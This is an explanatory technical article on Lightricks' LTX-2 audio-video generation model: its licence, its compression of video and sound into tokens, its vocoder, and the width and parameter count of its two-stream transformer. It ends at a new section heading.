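# How LTX-2 generates synchronized audio and video in one model

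## What LTX-2 is and how a clip is made

LTX-2 is an AI model that turns a written description into a short video with sound, which can include speech, music, background noise and foley (the sounds of visible actions, such as footsteps or a closing door). Lightricks, the Israeli company behind the photo editor Facetune, built the model and published its weights, the roughly 19 billion learned numbers that define it, in January 2026. Most earlier video models made silent clips, and users who wanted sound added it with a second model. LTX-2 generates the video and sound together, and each affects the other during generation.

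### Releases and licence

Lightricks released its first video model, LTX-Video, in November 2024. It had 2 billion parameters, or weights, and produced no sound. Lightricks (2025) announced LTX-2 on October 23, 2025, promising synchronized sound, 4K resolution at 50 frames per second and 10-second clips. The weights were to follow "later this fall", according to Open Source For You's *Lightricks Launches LTX-2 to Democratise 4K AI Video Production* (2025). Lightricks released them in January 2026, with the code and a technical paper, *LTX-2* (2026), by HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues at the company. By then, the advertised maximum clip length had doubled to 20 seconds.

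Two successors followed in the same year, LTX-2.3 in March and LTX-2.5 in August, both with 22 billion parameters. They share the basic idea but differ in some parts. The model card for LTX-2.5, for example, lists a new text encoder and a new video decoder. The paper describes the January model, and so does everything below unless a later version is named. Lightricks appears to have removed that model from its own paid service, since LTX's *API Changelog* has an entry headed "LTX-2 removal" under August 16, 2026, but anyone who downloaded the weights can still run them. Lightricks plans to split by the end of 2026 and move its video models to a separate company called LTX under co-founder Zeev Farbman, who is also one of the paper's authors, according to Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026).

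The January release was fairly complete for its kind, but it did not include the training data. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* lists the full model at three levels of numerical precision (the lower ones need less memory) and a distilled model, trained to reach a similar result in far fewer steps. It also lists the distilled version as a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes the full model's behaviour, and two latent upscalers, one that doubles a clip's resolution and one that doubles its frame rate. The code includes ready-made generation programs and a trainer. In the company's release post, *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source*, Johnson presents the trainer as a way to fine-tune or extend the model. Open Source For You had counted "datasets" among the components released in October, but Lightricks' January licence expressly excludes the training data.

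LTX-2 is not open source in the usual sense, although Lightricks calls it that in both the paper and the release post. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition most programmers go by, accepts only licences that don't discriminate against any person, group or field of use. The LTX-2 licence discriminates by both group and field of use. Individuals and organisations with annual revenue below $10 million, counted across all their affiliates, may use, modify and redistribute the model for free. Larger ones must buy a commercial licence. The licence also bars everyone from using the model for military purposes or medical advice, from using it commercially to train other AI systems (except versions of LTX-2), and from using it in products that compete with Lightricks' own unless Lightricks agrees separately. Anyone who passes on a modified version must do so under the same terms. Lightricks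 also reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", though it probably couldn't do this to a copy on someone's own disk.

ScanCode LicenseDB, an independent catalogue of software licences, lists the January licence as "Proprietary Free", and LTX has accurately described the release as "an open-weights model with commercial licensing". Farbman told Globes in August 2026 that companies under the $10 million line "can use the model for any purpose." He was speaking just after the launch of LTX-2.5, which has its own licence. His remark would overstate what the January licence allows, since even a two-person startup with a rival video editor would need Lightricks' permission.

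### Latents, tokens, attention and noise

One second of 1080p video at 24 frames per second holds about 50 million pixels, far too many for a large network to handle one by one. LTX-2 therefore works on latents, which are compressed numerical representations of video or sound. In a network called a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder turns a signal into latents and a decoder turns latents back into the signal. LTX-2 has one VAE for video and another for sound. The sound VAE's input and output are both mel spectrograms, which show the energy in each frequency band over time. A separate network, the vocoder, turns the decoded spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

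Before the main network can use the latents, the program arranges them into a sequence of tokens, each of which is a vector (a list of numbers). A video token represents a small block of the picture over a few frames, and an audio token represents about 1/25 of a second of sound.

The main network is a transformer, the design that also underlies chatbots. A transformer passes its sequence of tokens through a stack of blocks, and each block revises every token. Part of the revision looks at one token at a time. The other part is attention, in which tokens gather information from one another. For every token $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $z_i$, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

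$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. LTX-2 uses cross-attention to link picture with sound and both with the prompt.

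With $N$ tokens, self-attention computes $N\times N$ weights, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. In an example from *LTX-Core*, Lightricks' documentation of the model's code, a clip of 33 frames at 512 by 512 pixels, about 1.4 seconds long, becomes a grid of 5 by 16 by 16 latent positions. That makes 1,280 tokens and about 1.6 million pairs. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs, about 26 million. If each pixel of the original clip were a token, there would be about 75 trillion pairs. The rest of the transformer's computation grows only in proportion to $N$, so the quadratic growth becomes a problem mainly for large or long clips. Audio needs much less computation. The same 1.4 seconds come to about 34 audio tokens, and cross-attention between them and the 1,280 video tokens adds only about 44,000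 pairs in each direction.

The transformer does not write out a clip from beginning to end the way a chatbot writes a sentence. It starts from random numbers in the place of all the latents at once and removes the noise in steps. A network of this kind is a diffusion transformer. In training, the program takes the latents $x_0$ of a real clip and mixes them with random noise $\varepsilon$ at some noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

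$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,x_0+\sigma\,\varepsilon$$

The network sees the mixture, the noise level and a caption, and has to predict the direction $\varepsilon-x_0$, which runs from the data to the noise. This method is called flow matching. To generate a clip, the program starts at $\sigma=1$, where there is nothing but noise, asks the network for its prediction $\hat u$, and moves a little way in the opposite direction, to a lower noise level $\sigma'$:

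$$x_{\sigma'}=x_\sigma+(\sigma'-\sigma)\,\hat u$$

The network then makes another prediction from the new position. One big step would be faster but give a poor result. When the input is pure noise, thousands of different clips are still compatible with the prompt, and training on squared error pushes the network towards predicting something like their average, which is a blur. A small step towards the blur rules out some of these clips, so the next prediction is sharper, and the process repeats until a single clip is left. The full LTX-2 model needs a few dozen steps, and the distilled one needs eight.

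### One prompt from text to sound

Suppose the prompt asks for a woman at a bus stop who says "The last one has gone" while rain falls on the roof of the shelter. A text encoder built on Gemma 3, a language model from Google, turns the prompt into vectors, and two small transformers called text connectors refine these into one version for the picture and another for the sound. The program then fills two arrays with random numbers, one in the shape of the video latents for the requested size and length, the other in the shape of the audio latents. Both go into the main transformer, which has two parallel streams, one for video with 14 billion parameters and one for audio with 5 billion. Each stream has 48 blocks, and every block performs four operations in order. The tokens of a stream attend to each other, then to the prompt, then to the tokens of the other stream, and finally a feed-forward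 layer processes each token separately. The third operation lets the video tokens around the woman's mouth draw on the audio tokens for the same moment, and lets the audio tokens draw on the picture of the shelter. After the last block, each stream outputs a prediction, and the program uses these to remove some of the noise from both sets of latents. It repeats this process until the noise is gone. An upscaler may then raise the resolution of the video latents for a further round of refinement. The video decoder turns the finished latents into frames, the audio decoder turns its latents into a mel spectrogram, and the vocoder turns that into a stereo waveform with 24,000 samples per second.

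LTX-2 uses the encoder halves of its two VAEs only during training and when a user supplies an image, a video or a recording for it to work from.

### Why generate picture and sound together

The older way to make a video with sound was a pipeline of two models. Either the first model makes a silent video from the prompt and the second adds sound to fit, or the first makes the sound and the second makes a video from it. HaCohen and colleagues argue that such pipelines are "inherently suboptimal" because they "fail to model the full joint distribution" of picture and sound, meaning the probabilities of all the possible combinations of the two. In their example, speech drives the movement of the lips, and the visible surroundings shape the acoustics, such as the echo on a voice. Whichever the pipeline makes first, picture or sound, is therefore made without information it needs from the other.

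As a point about probability, though, the claim is wrong. Write $v$ for the video, $a$ for the audio and $t$ for the prompt. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(v,a\mid t)=p(v\mid t)\,p(a\mid v,t)$$

and this holds for every distribution, whatever causes what. The first factor is a silent video model. The second is a model that adds sound to a finished video and also has the prompt. If both were perfect, running them one after the other would produce exactly the same range of clips, with the same frequencies, as a perfect joint model. At the bus stop, the perfect silent model would show a woman whose lips form "The last one has gone" at a natural pace, because that is what footage of someone saying the line looks like. The perfect sound model would take the timing from her lips and the echo from the shelter. The opposite order works equally well on paper. Language models are a familiar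 case of the same thing: they produce text from left to right, although the end of a sentence often determines how it has to begin.

The case for joint generation must therefore rest on what imperfect models lose. Let $q$ stand for the distribution that trained models actually produce. A standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, splits along the same lines as the chain rule:

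$$D\big(p(v,a|t)\,\|\,q(v,a|t)\big)=D\big(p(v|t)\,\|\,q(v|t)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\,D\big(p(a|v,t)\,\|\,q(a|v,t)\big)$$

The first term is the error in the picture alone, and the second is the error in the sound given a real picture. A joint model's error splits the same way, so the formula doesn't favour either design. But in a pipeline the first term depends only on the silent video model, so improving the sound model can't reduce it. In a joint model, what the network learns from sound can also improve the picture.

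This probably matters most for lip movements. A silent video model has to learn them from footage without sound, with at best a transcript that has no timing. The mouth also fills a small part of most frames, so mistakes there barely affect an error averaged over the whole picture. Access to the audio gives the same network a nearly direct indication of which mouth shape belongs at which moment. A silent model could in principle learn to do equally well without it, but would need much more data or capacity.

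Generating the video first and the sound second makes things worse, because the sound model cannot fix the video model's mistakes. Suppose the video model produces a woman whose mouth opens and closes without forming words. The sound model learned from real footage, where this does not happen, so it can fit a voice to her lips or to the prompt but not to both. The second term in the formula does not count this error either, because it averages over real videos. In joint denoising, neither the video nor the sound is final until late, so the mouth and the voice can adjust to each other at every step.

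Pipelines have some other weaknesses that are easier to fix. A sound model that gets only the video, without the prompt, samples from $p(a\mid v)$, and the chain rule no longer applies. The model can't tell from the picture which language the woman speaks or that there is thunder somewhere out of view. Giving it the prompt as well fixes this. HaCohen and colleagues also point out that most existing models that make sound from text specialise in speech, music or foley, so the bus stop clip might need two of them and somebody to mix the results. A general sound model would remove that problem.

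Their remaining objection to generating the video first is that it "may lack the necessary visual cues for complex soundscapes." This objection is weaker than it looks, because where the picture leaves the sound open, any sound that suits the prompt will do. Missing cues are a problem only if the sound should have changed the picture, for example if the woman should have looked up at the thunder. In that case, the error is in the silent video model's output.

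Pipelines also have advantages. A user can replace the sound and keep the picture, and the video model can learn from silent footage that is of little use for joint training. HaCohen and colleagues trained LTX-2 only on clips from their earlier dataset that had informative sound. A joint design doesn't guarantee that picture and sound will match. HaCohen and colleagues report that in scenes with several speakers, the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character, a mismatch that joint generation ought to prevent. In the model card, Lightricks warns that audio without speech may be of lower quality, which weakens the part of the argument for joint generation that concerns room sound and foley.

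LTX-2 could be used to test directly whether generating picture and sound together improves synchronization. Because video and audio have separate latents, the same model can also add sound to an existing video or make a video for an existing recording, and by March 2026 Lightricks' code included a ready-made program for the second task. One could generate a hundred clips in a single run each, generate a hundred more from the same prompts in two runs each, picture first and sound second, and ask viewers which set is better synchronized. Because both sets would come from the same weights, this would measure what denoising picture and sound together adds. Measuring the benefit of training on both together would require a second experiment, with a separately trained silent model. HaCohen and colleagues report neither experiment. They compare LTX-2 with Ovi, Veo 3 and Sora 2, which are complete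 systems with different training data and sizes, and they describe Ovi and Veo 3 as also generating picture and sound jointly.

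## How video and sound are compressed into tokens

LTX-2's video VAE replaces every 192 numbers with one, while its audio VAE, which works on spectrograms, replaces only four numbers with one. The running example below is a clip of about five seconds, with 121 frames of 768 by 512 pixels at 24 frames per second.

### The video VAE

A colour video is an array with three numbers (red, green and blue) for every pixel of every frame. For a clip of $F$ frames, each $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, the encoder outputs a much smaller array with 128 numbers, or channels, at each position. Lightricks gives the sizes in its LTX-Core documentation:

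$$(3,\;F,\;H,\;W)\;\longrightarrow\;\Big(128,\;1+\tfrac{F-1}{8},\;\tfrac{H}{32},\;\tfrac{W}{32}\Big)$$

Each position in the smaller array becomes one video token. Leaving aside the first frame, a position stands for 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames, so the compression is

$$\frac{32\times 32\times 8\times 3}{128}=\frac{24{,}576}{128}=192$$

This ratio compares the number of values in each. Video normally uses 8 bits for each colour value, and latents usually use 16 bits for each value, so the ratio in bits is closer to 96 to 1.

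The encoder first regroups every 4 by 4 square of pixels into one position with 48 numbers, which loses nothing. After that, convolutions (small filters that slide over height, width and time) alternate with steps that halve one or more dimensions. For the example clip, the sizes run as follows:

| Step | Frames | Height × width |
|---|---|---|
| Input video | 121 | 512 × 768 |
| Regroup 4 × 4 pixels | 121 | 128 × 192 |
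| Halve height and width | 121 | 64 × 96 |
| Halve time | 61 | 64 × 96 |
| Halve all three | 31 | 32 × 48 |
| Halve all three | 16 | 16 × 24 |

The result is 16 × 16 × 24 = 6,144 video tokens.

The encoder accepts only certain frame counts because it is causal. The latents for a given moment depend on that moment and earlier frames, never on later ones. The first frame has nothing before it, so the encoder gives it its own latent frame. Each halving in time then turns $n$ frames into $1+(n-1)/2$. For three halvings to give whole numbers, the frame count must be one more than a multiple of 8, so a clip can have 1, 9, 17 or 121 frames but not 120. At 24 frames per second, this rules out a clip of exactly five seconds. If a user supplies a 120-frame video, the code drops the last seven frames and encodes the remaining 113. The decoder doubles the number of frames three times and discards one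 surplus frame each time, which turns 16 latent frames back into 121 frames.

The encoder compresses the first frame less than the rest because each 32 by 32 block covers one frame instead of eight. It turns the block's 3,072 numbers into 128, a ratio of 24 to 1, which lowers the average for the example clip to 181.5 to 1.

Lightricks developed this design for its earlier silent model. HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025) report in *LTX-Video* that non-causal VAEs were easier to train to a good reconstruction than causal ones. They still chose a causal encoder because it can treat an image as a one-frame video, which makes it easier to train on images and videos together and to start a clip from a user's picture. In LTX-2, the encoder is causal, but the decoder builds each frame using latent frames from before and after it.

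Other video models of the time compressed less. Most turned 8 by 8 pixels over four or eight frames into 16 channels, a ratio of 48 or 96 to 1, and then bundled each 2 by 2 square of latent positions into one token just before the transformer. LTX-Video moved the bundling to the start of the encoder, which is the regrouping step in the table. An LTX token holds 128 numbers and covers 8,192 pixels, compared with 64 numbers and 1,024 or 2,048 pixels for a bundled token in the older designs. The example clip would take about 24,600 tokens with the 96-to-1 design and about 47,600 with the 48-to-1 design, so self-attention would have to compute 16 or 60 times as many pairs as it does with LTX tokens.

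Bundling more latents together would give the same number of tokens, but it would keep the repetition between neighbouring latents, which share much of the same information. An encoder that has to fit everything into 128 channels learns to remove that repetition. HaCohen and colleagues checked this on 128 video samples. Early in training many channels rose and fell together, and by the end they were nearly uncorrelated.

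The LTX-Video team changed the usual training method to get the encoder to use all 128 channels. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, and during training the decoder receives a random sample from the distribution they define. A penalty, the KL loss, keeps the samples close to a standard normal distribution, so that the decoder can handle latents that are slightly off, as a transformer's always are. With many channels, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to set the mean of some channels to zero and their variance to one, so that they carry no information. To prevent this, the team made the encoder predict a single variance for all the channels, which spreads the penalty evenly. After training, the encoder outputs just the means, rescaled channel by channel.

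### What the compression costs

The LTX-Video paper acknowledges that such high compression "inherently limits the representation of fine details." The loss is worst for intricate detail in fast motion. In a still shot of a brick wall, eight successive frames are nearly identical, so 128 numbers have to describe what is in effect one small picture. If the wall rushes past the camera, the frames differ, and the same 128 numbers have to describe eight small pictures.

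Lip movements are also hard to compress. If the woman at the bus stop has a mouth 40 pixels wide, it covers two or three latent positions across. Each latent frame lasts a third of a second at 24 frames per second, long enough for perhaps three to five speech sounds. The convolutions overlap, so nearby latents also contain information about the mouth, but the video VAE still has little capacity to represent the movements that matter most for synchronized speech.

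The LTX-Video team tried to limit the damage in two ways, the first of which was to change how they trained the VAE. A decoder trained only to minimise squared error produces blur wherever it lacks information. A common remedy is to train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real pictures from reconstructed ones, and to penalise the decoder whenever the discriminator succeeds. The discriminator normally gets one picture at a time, often in small patches, and a blurred patch could be either a fault or an out-of-focus background. In LTX-Video, the discriminator gets the original and the reconstruction together and has to classify which is which, so blur that appears in both is not evidence of a fault. The team also penalised differences in wavelet coefficients, which describe the detail in a video at several scales.

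The other remedy was to have the decoder do part of the denoising. The transformer stops while the latents still contain a little noise, and the decoder turns them directly into clean pixels. It can therefore generate detail that the latents are too coarse to represent. HaCohen and colleagues trained the decoder on noise levels from 0 to 0.2, then compared videos decoded at a noise level of 0.05 with videos in which the decoder did no denoising. In an internal survey, viewers "strongly preferred" the first set, especially where there was a lot of motion, but the paper gives no percentages. Neither this paper nor the one on LTX-2 gives a standard score for how closely the VAE reproduces a video, such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, so it's hard to say how much detail the compression loses.

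LTX-2 has the same compression but not the denoising decoder. The code still supports one, but the video decoder in the January release takes no noise level and adds no noise. HaCohen and colleagues write in the LTX-2 paper that the model builds on LTX-Video's latent space, but they don't mention this change. Perhaps improvements elsewhere made the extra step unnecessary, but in March 2026 Farbman of Lightricks wrote in *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop* that hair and edge detail in earlier versions had been "softer than we would have liked".

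### From stereo sound to audio tokens

A sound recording is a list of samples, each of which gives the air pressure at one instant. To encode one, the program converts it to stereo with 16,000 samples per second in each channel. It then divides each channel into overlapping windows of 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, with a new window starting every 160 samples, or 100 times per second. For each window, it measures the energy in 64 frequency bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz. The bands widen as frequency rises, following the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch. This produces two mel spectrograms, one for each channel, with 64 values for every hundredth of a second.

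The audio encoder handles the pair much like a picture with two colour channels instead of three. It halves the resolution in both time and frequency twice, reducing 100 steps per second to 25 and 64 frequency bands to 16 positions. It outputs eight channels at each position and, like the video encoder, is causal in time.

The program joins the 8 numbers at each of the 16 frequency positions into one vector of 8 × 16 = 128 numbers, rather than making each position a separate token as it does with the picture. This gives 25 audio tokens per second, each with a position only in time. A video token also has 128 numbers, but the two kinds are otherwise different. HaCohen and colleagues say only that LTX-Video's compact latents inspired the audio latents.

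Audio is compressed far less than video. One second of stereo sound contains 32,000 samples. The two spectrograms represent it with 12,800 values, and the encoder reduces these to 3,200. The overall reduction is tenfold, with a factor of 2.5 from the spectrograms and 4 from the encoder.

The example clip lasts 121/24 = 5.04 seconds, so it has about 126 audio tokens alongside its 6,144 video tokens, or roughly one audio token for every 49 video tokens. The number of video tokens depends on the number of frames, while the number of audio tokens depends on the clip's duration. At 50 frames per second, the same 121 frames would still make 6,144 video tokens, but the clip would last 2.4 seconds and have only about 60 audio tokens.

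### The vocoder

After generation, the audio decoder turns the latents back into two mel spectrograms. These record how much energy there is in each frequency band but not the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, so many different waveforms have the same spectrogram. The vocoder must generate a matching waveform that sounds natural.

LTX-2's vocoder is a modified version of HiFi-GAN, a 2020 design that is also trained with discriminators. It takes the two spectrograms together, as 128 values for each hundredth of a second, and stretches them in time in five stages, by factors of 6, 5, 2, 2 and 2. Between the stages, convolutions of several lengths add finer detail to the waveform. The five stages multiply the number of time steps by 240, from 100 per second to 24,000 audio samples per second.

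HiFi-GAN originally produced a single channel. HaCohen and colleagues doubled the number of channels inside the network and trained it to generate left and right jointly, which they say preserves "spatial consistency". Listeners locate a sound partly from the difference in loudness between their ears and partly from a delay of less than a millisecond between one ear and the other. The two spectrograms preserve the loudness difference but lose most of the delay because they discard phase. Two independent vocoders would generate phases separately, so the delay between left and right would be arbitrary. A joint vocoder can generate phases that fit together, though it still can't recover the original delay.

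The vocoder also has to infer the highest frequencies. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can't represent anything above 8,000 Hz, because a higher tone produces exactly the same samples as a lower one. For a tone of 9,000 Hz, at every sample $n$,

$$\cos\!\Big(2\pi\cdot\tfrac{9000}{16000}\,n\Big)=\cos\!\Big(2\pi\cdot\tfrac{7000}{16000}\,n\Big)$$

To avoid such confusions, audio software filters out frequencies above half the sampling rate before it converts a recording. The spectrograms therefore end at 8,000 Hz, and so does all the sound the transformer generates.

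The vocoder turns each spectrogram step into 240 samples, which gives 24,000 samples per second and allows frequencies up to 12,000 Hz. Simply reversing the spectrogram would give 160 samples per step, the number between windows, and return to 16,000 samples per second. The vocoder has to fill the range from 8,000 to 12,000 Hz with whatever usually accompanies the sound below it. This should work fairly well for speech, which is mainly missing the highest frequencies of consonants like *s* and *f*, because their hiss continues upwards predictably. The high frequencies of cymbals and jingling keys are harder to predict. Frequencies above 12,000 Hz are missing altogether, although young listeners can hear up to about 20,000 Hz.

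HaCohen and colleagues say the low rate is for computational efficiency. It can't save computation by reducing the number of audio tokens, because that number depends on the steps per second and not on the highest frequency. But a wider frequency range would require each token to describe more with its 128 numbers, or to contain more numbers.

### Why picture and sound have separate latent spaces

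HaCohen and colleagues call the separation of the two latent spaces "fundamental to our approach". An alternative would be a single set of vectors, each describing both the picture and the sound at one moment. This would be awkward because, at 24 frames per second, the video has three latent frames per second while the audio has 25 tokens. At the video's rate, each vector would have to describe a third of a second of sound, enough for a whole syllable. At the audio's rate, the example clip would need about 48,000 video tokens instead of 6,144. A fixed match between the two would also stop working whenever the frame rate changed.

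Encoding video and audio into separate latent spaces allows each to be compressed by a different amount. It also lets the transformer mark video tokens with a position in height, width and time, and audio tokens with only a time. Lightricks could also give each stream a different number of parameters. Adding sound to a finished video would be much harder if every vector mixed the two.

HaCohen and colleagues did not test a shared space against separate ones, so the case for separate spaces rests on these arguments. Another practical reason, which they don't list, is that LTX-2 extends a video model Lightricks had already trained, and a new shared space would have made much of that training useless.

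The disadvantage is that the two decoders work independently. The video decoder turns each latent frame into eight video frames without access to the audio latents, and the vocoder produces sound without access to the video. Any synchronization must already be in the latents, so it depends on how the transformer matches the two kinds of token in time.

### Changes in LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5

Lightricks replaced the video VAE in LTX-2.3. According to Farbman, the company rebuilt the VAE's architecture and trained it on better data, and the new latents preserve textures and edges better. The new VAE still compresses each block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames into 128 channels, so the token counts haven't changed. But the channels encode the video differently, so a transformer trained on the old latents would need further training to use the new ones.

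The sound also changed. LTX credits the cleaner audio to filtered training data and a new vocoder on its page for the model, but mentions only the filtering in its changelog. We can't tell how much the vocoder contributed without a test that changes only one of them.

The later vocoder works in two steps. A first network stretches the spectrograms by a factor of 160 into a waveform at 16,000 samples per second. A second network then performs bandwidth extension. It computes a new mel spectrogram from this waveform, with 200 steps per second instead of 100, and stretches it by a factor of 240 to reach 48,000 samples per second. Lightricks' *LTX-2.5-Diffusers* model card confirms this output rate, which is enough to cover the range of human hearing. The extension still starts from sound that ends at 8,000 Hz, so the LTX-2.5 vocoder infers the top two thirds of the frequency range it outputs,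 compared with the top third in LTX-2. The result may well sound better, but the higher sampling rate doesn't mean that the transformer generates more of the sound.

LTX-2.5 also has two video decoders to choose from. One is convolutional, like the decoder in LTX-2, and converts the latents to video in a single pass. The other is a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it, guided by the latents. This goes further than the decoder in LTX-Video, which only finished the transformer's denoising. *LTX 2.5*, the company's list of files, describes the diffusion decoder as "higher quality, heavier" and the convolutional one as "faster, lighter". LTX's *What Is A VAE In Video Generation & Why It Matters* says the diffusion decoder helps most with faces, on-screen text and fast motion, where strong compression does the most damage. LTX gives no measurements to support these comparisons.

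LTX also writes that the diffusion decoder "recovers" facial detail, which is misleading. Both decoders work from the same latents, produced by the same encoder, so neither has access to detail that the encoder discarded. The diffusion decoder generates plausible detail instead. This hardly matters in a clip made entirely from a text prompt, since there is no original to compare it with. But if a user starts from a photograph of a real person or a product label, the decoded face or lettering could look sharp but differ from the original.

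Because the diffusion decoder starts from random noise, the same latents can give slightly different videos. Lightricks advises users who want a repeatable result to fix the random seed for decoding too. With its default attention code, the decoder needs tens of gigabytes of memory at video resolutions, so Lightricks recommends using a more efficient version of that code and decoding in overlapping tiles. Most of the decoder's early layers still process the whole clip, and only the last enlargement and the denoising run tile by tile. Each tile is denoised separately, so a tiled video never exactly matches an untiled one, and the differences are mainly near the tile borders.

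## The two-stream transformer

Each of the main transformer's 48 blocks has a video half and an audio half. HaCohen and colleagues describe the two streams as "identical in architecture", but they differ in width, the number of values that represent each token inside the transformer. The width is 4,096 for video and 2,048 for audio.

Each stream starts with a learned matrix that expands a token's 128 numbers to the stream's width. This gives the blocks room to store what they compute about the token, such as which object it belongs to. After the last block, another matrix reduces each token to 128 numbers, which are the prediction.

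### Inside one block

Most operations in a block follow the same pattern. The block normalises a token $x$, adjusts the result to the noise level, applies the operation $F$ and adds the outcome to the token:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+g\odot F\!\left((1+s)\odot\frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}+b\right),\qquad \text{rms}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the stream's width and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. RMS normalization divides each token by its root mean square, which brings all tokens to the same overall size. Each stream adds four corrections per block, 192 in all, so without normalization the later operations would receive inputs of very different sizes.

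In adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN), the vectors $s$, $b$ and $g$ depend on the noise level. The vectors $s$ and $b$ scale and shift the input, and the gate $g$ controls how much of the correction the block adds. For example, the gate could reduce the contribution of a block that mostly sharpens texture early on, when there is no texture yet. One small network per stream computes these vectors for all 48 blocks, and each block adds its own learned offsets. The largest matrix in the video stream's shared network has about 0.1 billion weights, so a separate copy for every block would require 4.8 billion.

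The first of the four operations is self-attention. The layer splits each token's query, key and value into 32 parts, called heads. Each head computes its own attention weights, so one can follow an object through time while another compares neighbouring areas of the same frame. A video head uses 128 numbers per token and an audio head uses 64. The layer then joins the heads' results and mixes them with an output matrix. It also normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which stops their products from growing so large that a single token gets all the weight. Self-attention is not causal, unlike the video encoder, so the tokens for the woman's face at the start of the bus stop clip can draw on the moment when she finishes her line.

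Text cross-attention comes second. Each stream has its own prompt vectors, which match its width, and all 48 blocks use the same vectors without updating them. In the block diagram that Lightricks published with the code, text cross-attention is the only one of the four operations without AdaLN, so the noise level can affect it only through the audio and video tokens.

The third operation, audio-video cross-attention, consists of two layers, one for each direction. Both take the text layer's output as input, so neither stream's update affects the other until later. Both layers use the audio stream's width of 2,048. A video token's query therefore has half as many numbers as the token, and the output matrix expands the result back to 4,096.

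The feed-forward layer comes last. It expands a video token from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers, applies a function that pushes most negative values close to zero, and reduces the result back to 4,096. In the audio stream, the sizes are 2,048 and 8,192. These layers contain half of each stream's own weights.

Because the blocks repeat, information can spread indirectly. In one block, the tokens around the woman's mouth can receive information about a stressed syllable from the audio stream. In the next, self-attention can pass it to the tokens for her eyebrows or hands.

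### Rebuilding the parameter count

HaCohen and colleagues give two different sizes for the model. In the abstract, the video stream has 14 billion parameters and the audio stream has 5 billion, for a total of 19 billion, the size they use when they compare speeds. In the conclusion, they describe a pretrained video model with 13 billion parameters, extended with an audio stream of 3 billion, for a total of 16 billion.

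The published configuration makes it possible to check. An attention layer of width $d$ has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output) with $d^2$ weights each. A feed-forward layer has two matrices with $4d^2$ each. A stream's self-attention, text cross-attention and feed-forward layer therefore have $4d^2+4d^2+8d^2=16d^2$ weights per block, and over 48 blocks this gives

$$48\times16\times4096^2\approx12.9\text{ billion},\qquad 48\times16\times2048^2\approx3.2\text{ billion}$$

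The audio stream is half as wide, so it has a quarter of the weights.

The cross-modal layers take more care because they connect two widths. In the direction from audio to video, the query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 2,048 and the output matrix does the reverse. The key and value matrices start from audio tokens and keep the width at 2,048. That makes

$$48\times\left(2\times4096\times2048+2\times2048^2\right)\approx1.2\text{ billion}$$

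In the other direction, the key and value matrices are the larger ones, and the total is the same. The code builds both layers with the audio stream's 32 heads of 64 dimensions each, which confirms the inner width. The rest of the transformer, mainly the networks that turn the noise level into scales, shifts and gates, adds about 0.3 billion parameters.

| Billions of parameters | Video | Audio |
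|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Text cross-attention | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Feed-forward layers | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| *Subtotal* | *12.9* | *3.2* |
| Cross-modal layer that updates this stream | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Everything else | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *Total* | *14.4* | *4.5* |

The two totals add up to 18.9 billion, which matches the advertised 19 billion. The table also suggests why the abstract and conclusion give different figures. The subtotals round to the conclusion's 13 and 3 billion. If each cross-modal layer counts towards the stream it updates, the totals are close to the abstract's 14 and 5 billion. The audio total only just rounds to 5 billion, but that figure could also come from subtracting 14 from 19.

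This is an inference, because HaCohen and colleagues don't explain either pair. The conclusion could also be left over from an earlier, smaller design, but the released configuration fits both pairs well enough without assuming one. On this reading, the video stream's extra billion parameters are for drawing on the sound, not for making better pictures.

### What the narrow audio stream saves

HaCohen and colleagues say the unequal widths ensure that "computational resources are spent where they are needed most". This is true of memory, but much less so of time. A weight is stored once but adds computation for every token that passes through it. The example clip has 49 video tokens for each audio token. At 1080p and the same frame rate, the ratio is about 260, and raising the frame rate to 50 frames per second roughly doubles it.

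The audio stream has so few tokens that its own layers account for less than 1 percent of the arithmetic in a denoising step on the example clip. Making the stream as wide as the video stream would raise that to about 3 percent. The cross-modal layers account for roughly 10 percent, because for each of the 6,144 video tokens they compute a key and a value for the audio stream to use, plus a query and an output for the video token itself. Most of the time that sound adds to a step is therefore spent in the cross-modal layers.

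If Lightricks had given everything on the audio side a width of 4,096, including the inside of the cross-modal layers, the transformer would have nearly 33 billion parameters instead of 19 billion. At 16 bits per weight, it would take up about 65 gigabytes instead of 38, which matters a great deal for a model meant to run on people's own machines. The arithmetic per step would grow by only about 13 percent. Lightricks could have avoided most of that increase by keeping the inside of the cross-modal layers at 2,048, since their inner width doesn't have to match either stream.

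It's less clear that a width of 2,048 is enough for the audio stream. HaCohen and colleagues report no comparison with a wider or narrower one, so the choice seems to rest on the general argument that sound is simpler than video. If sound without speech is worse because the stream lacks capacity, widening it would help with little extra computing time but considerably more memory. The cause could just as well be the training data or the audio VAE.

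### Ovi's two equal streams

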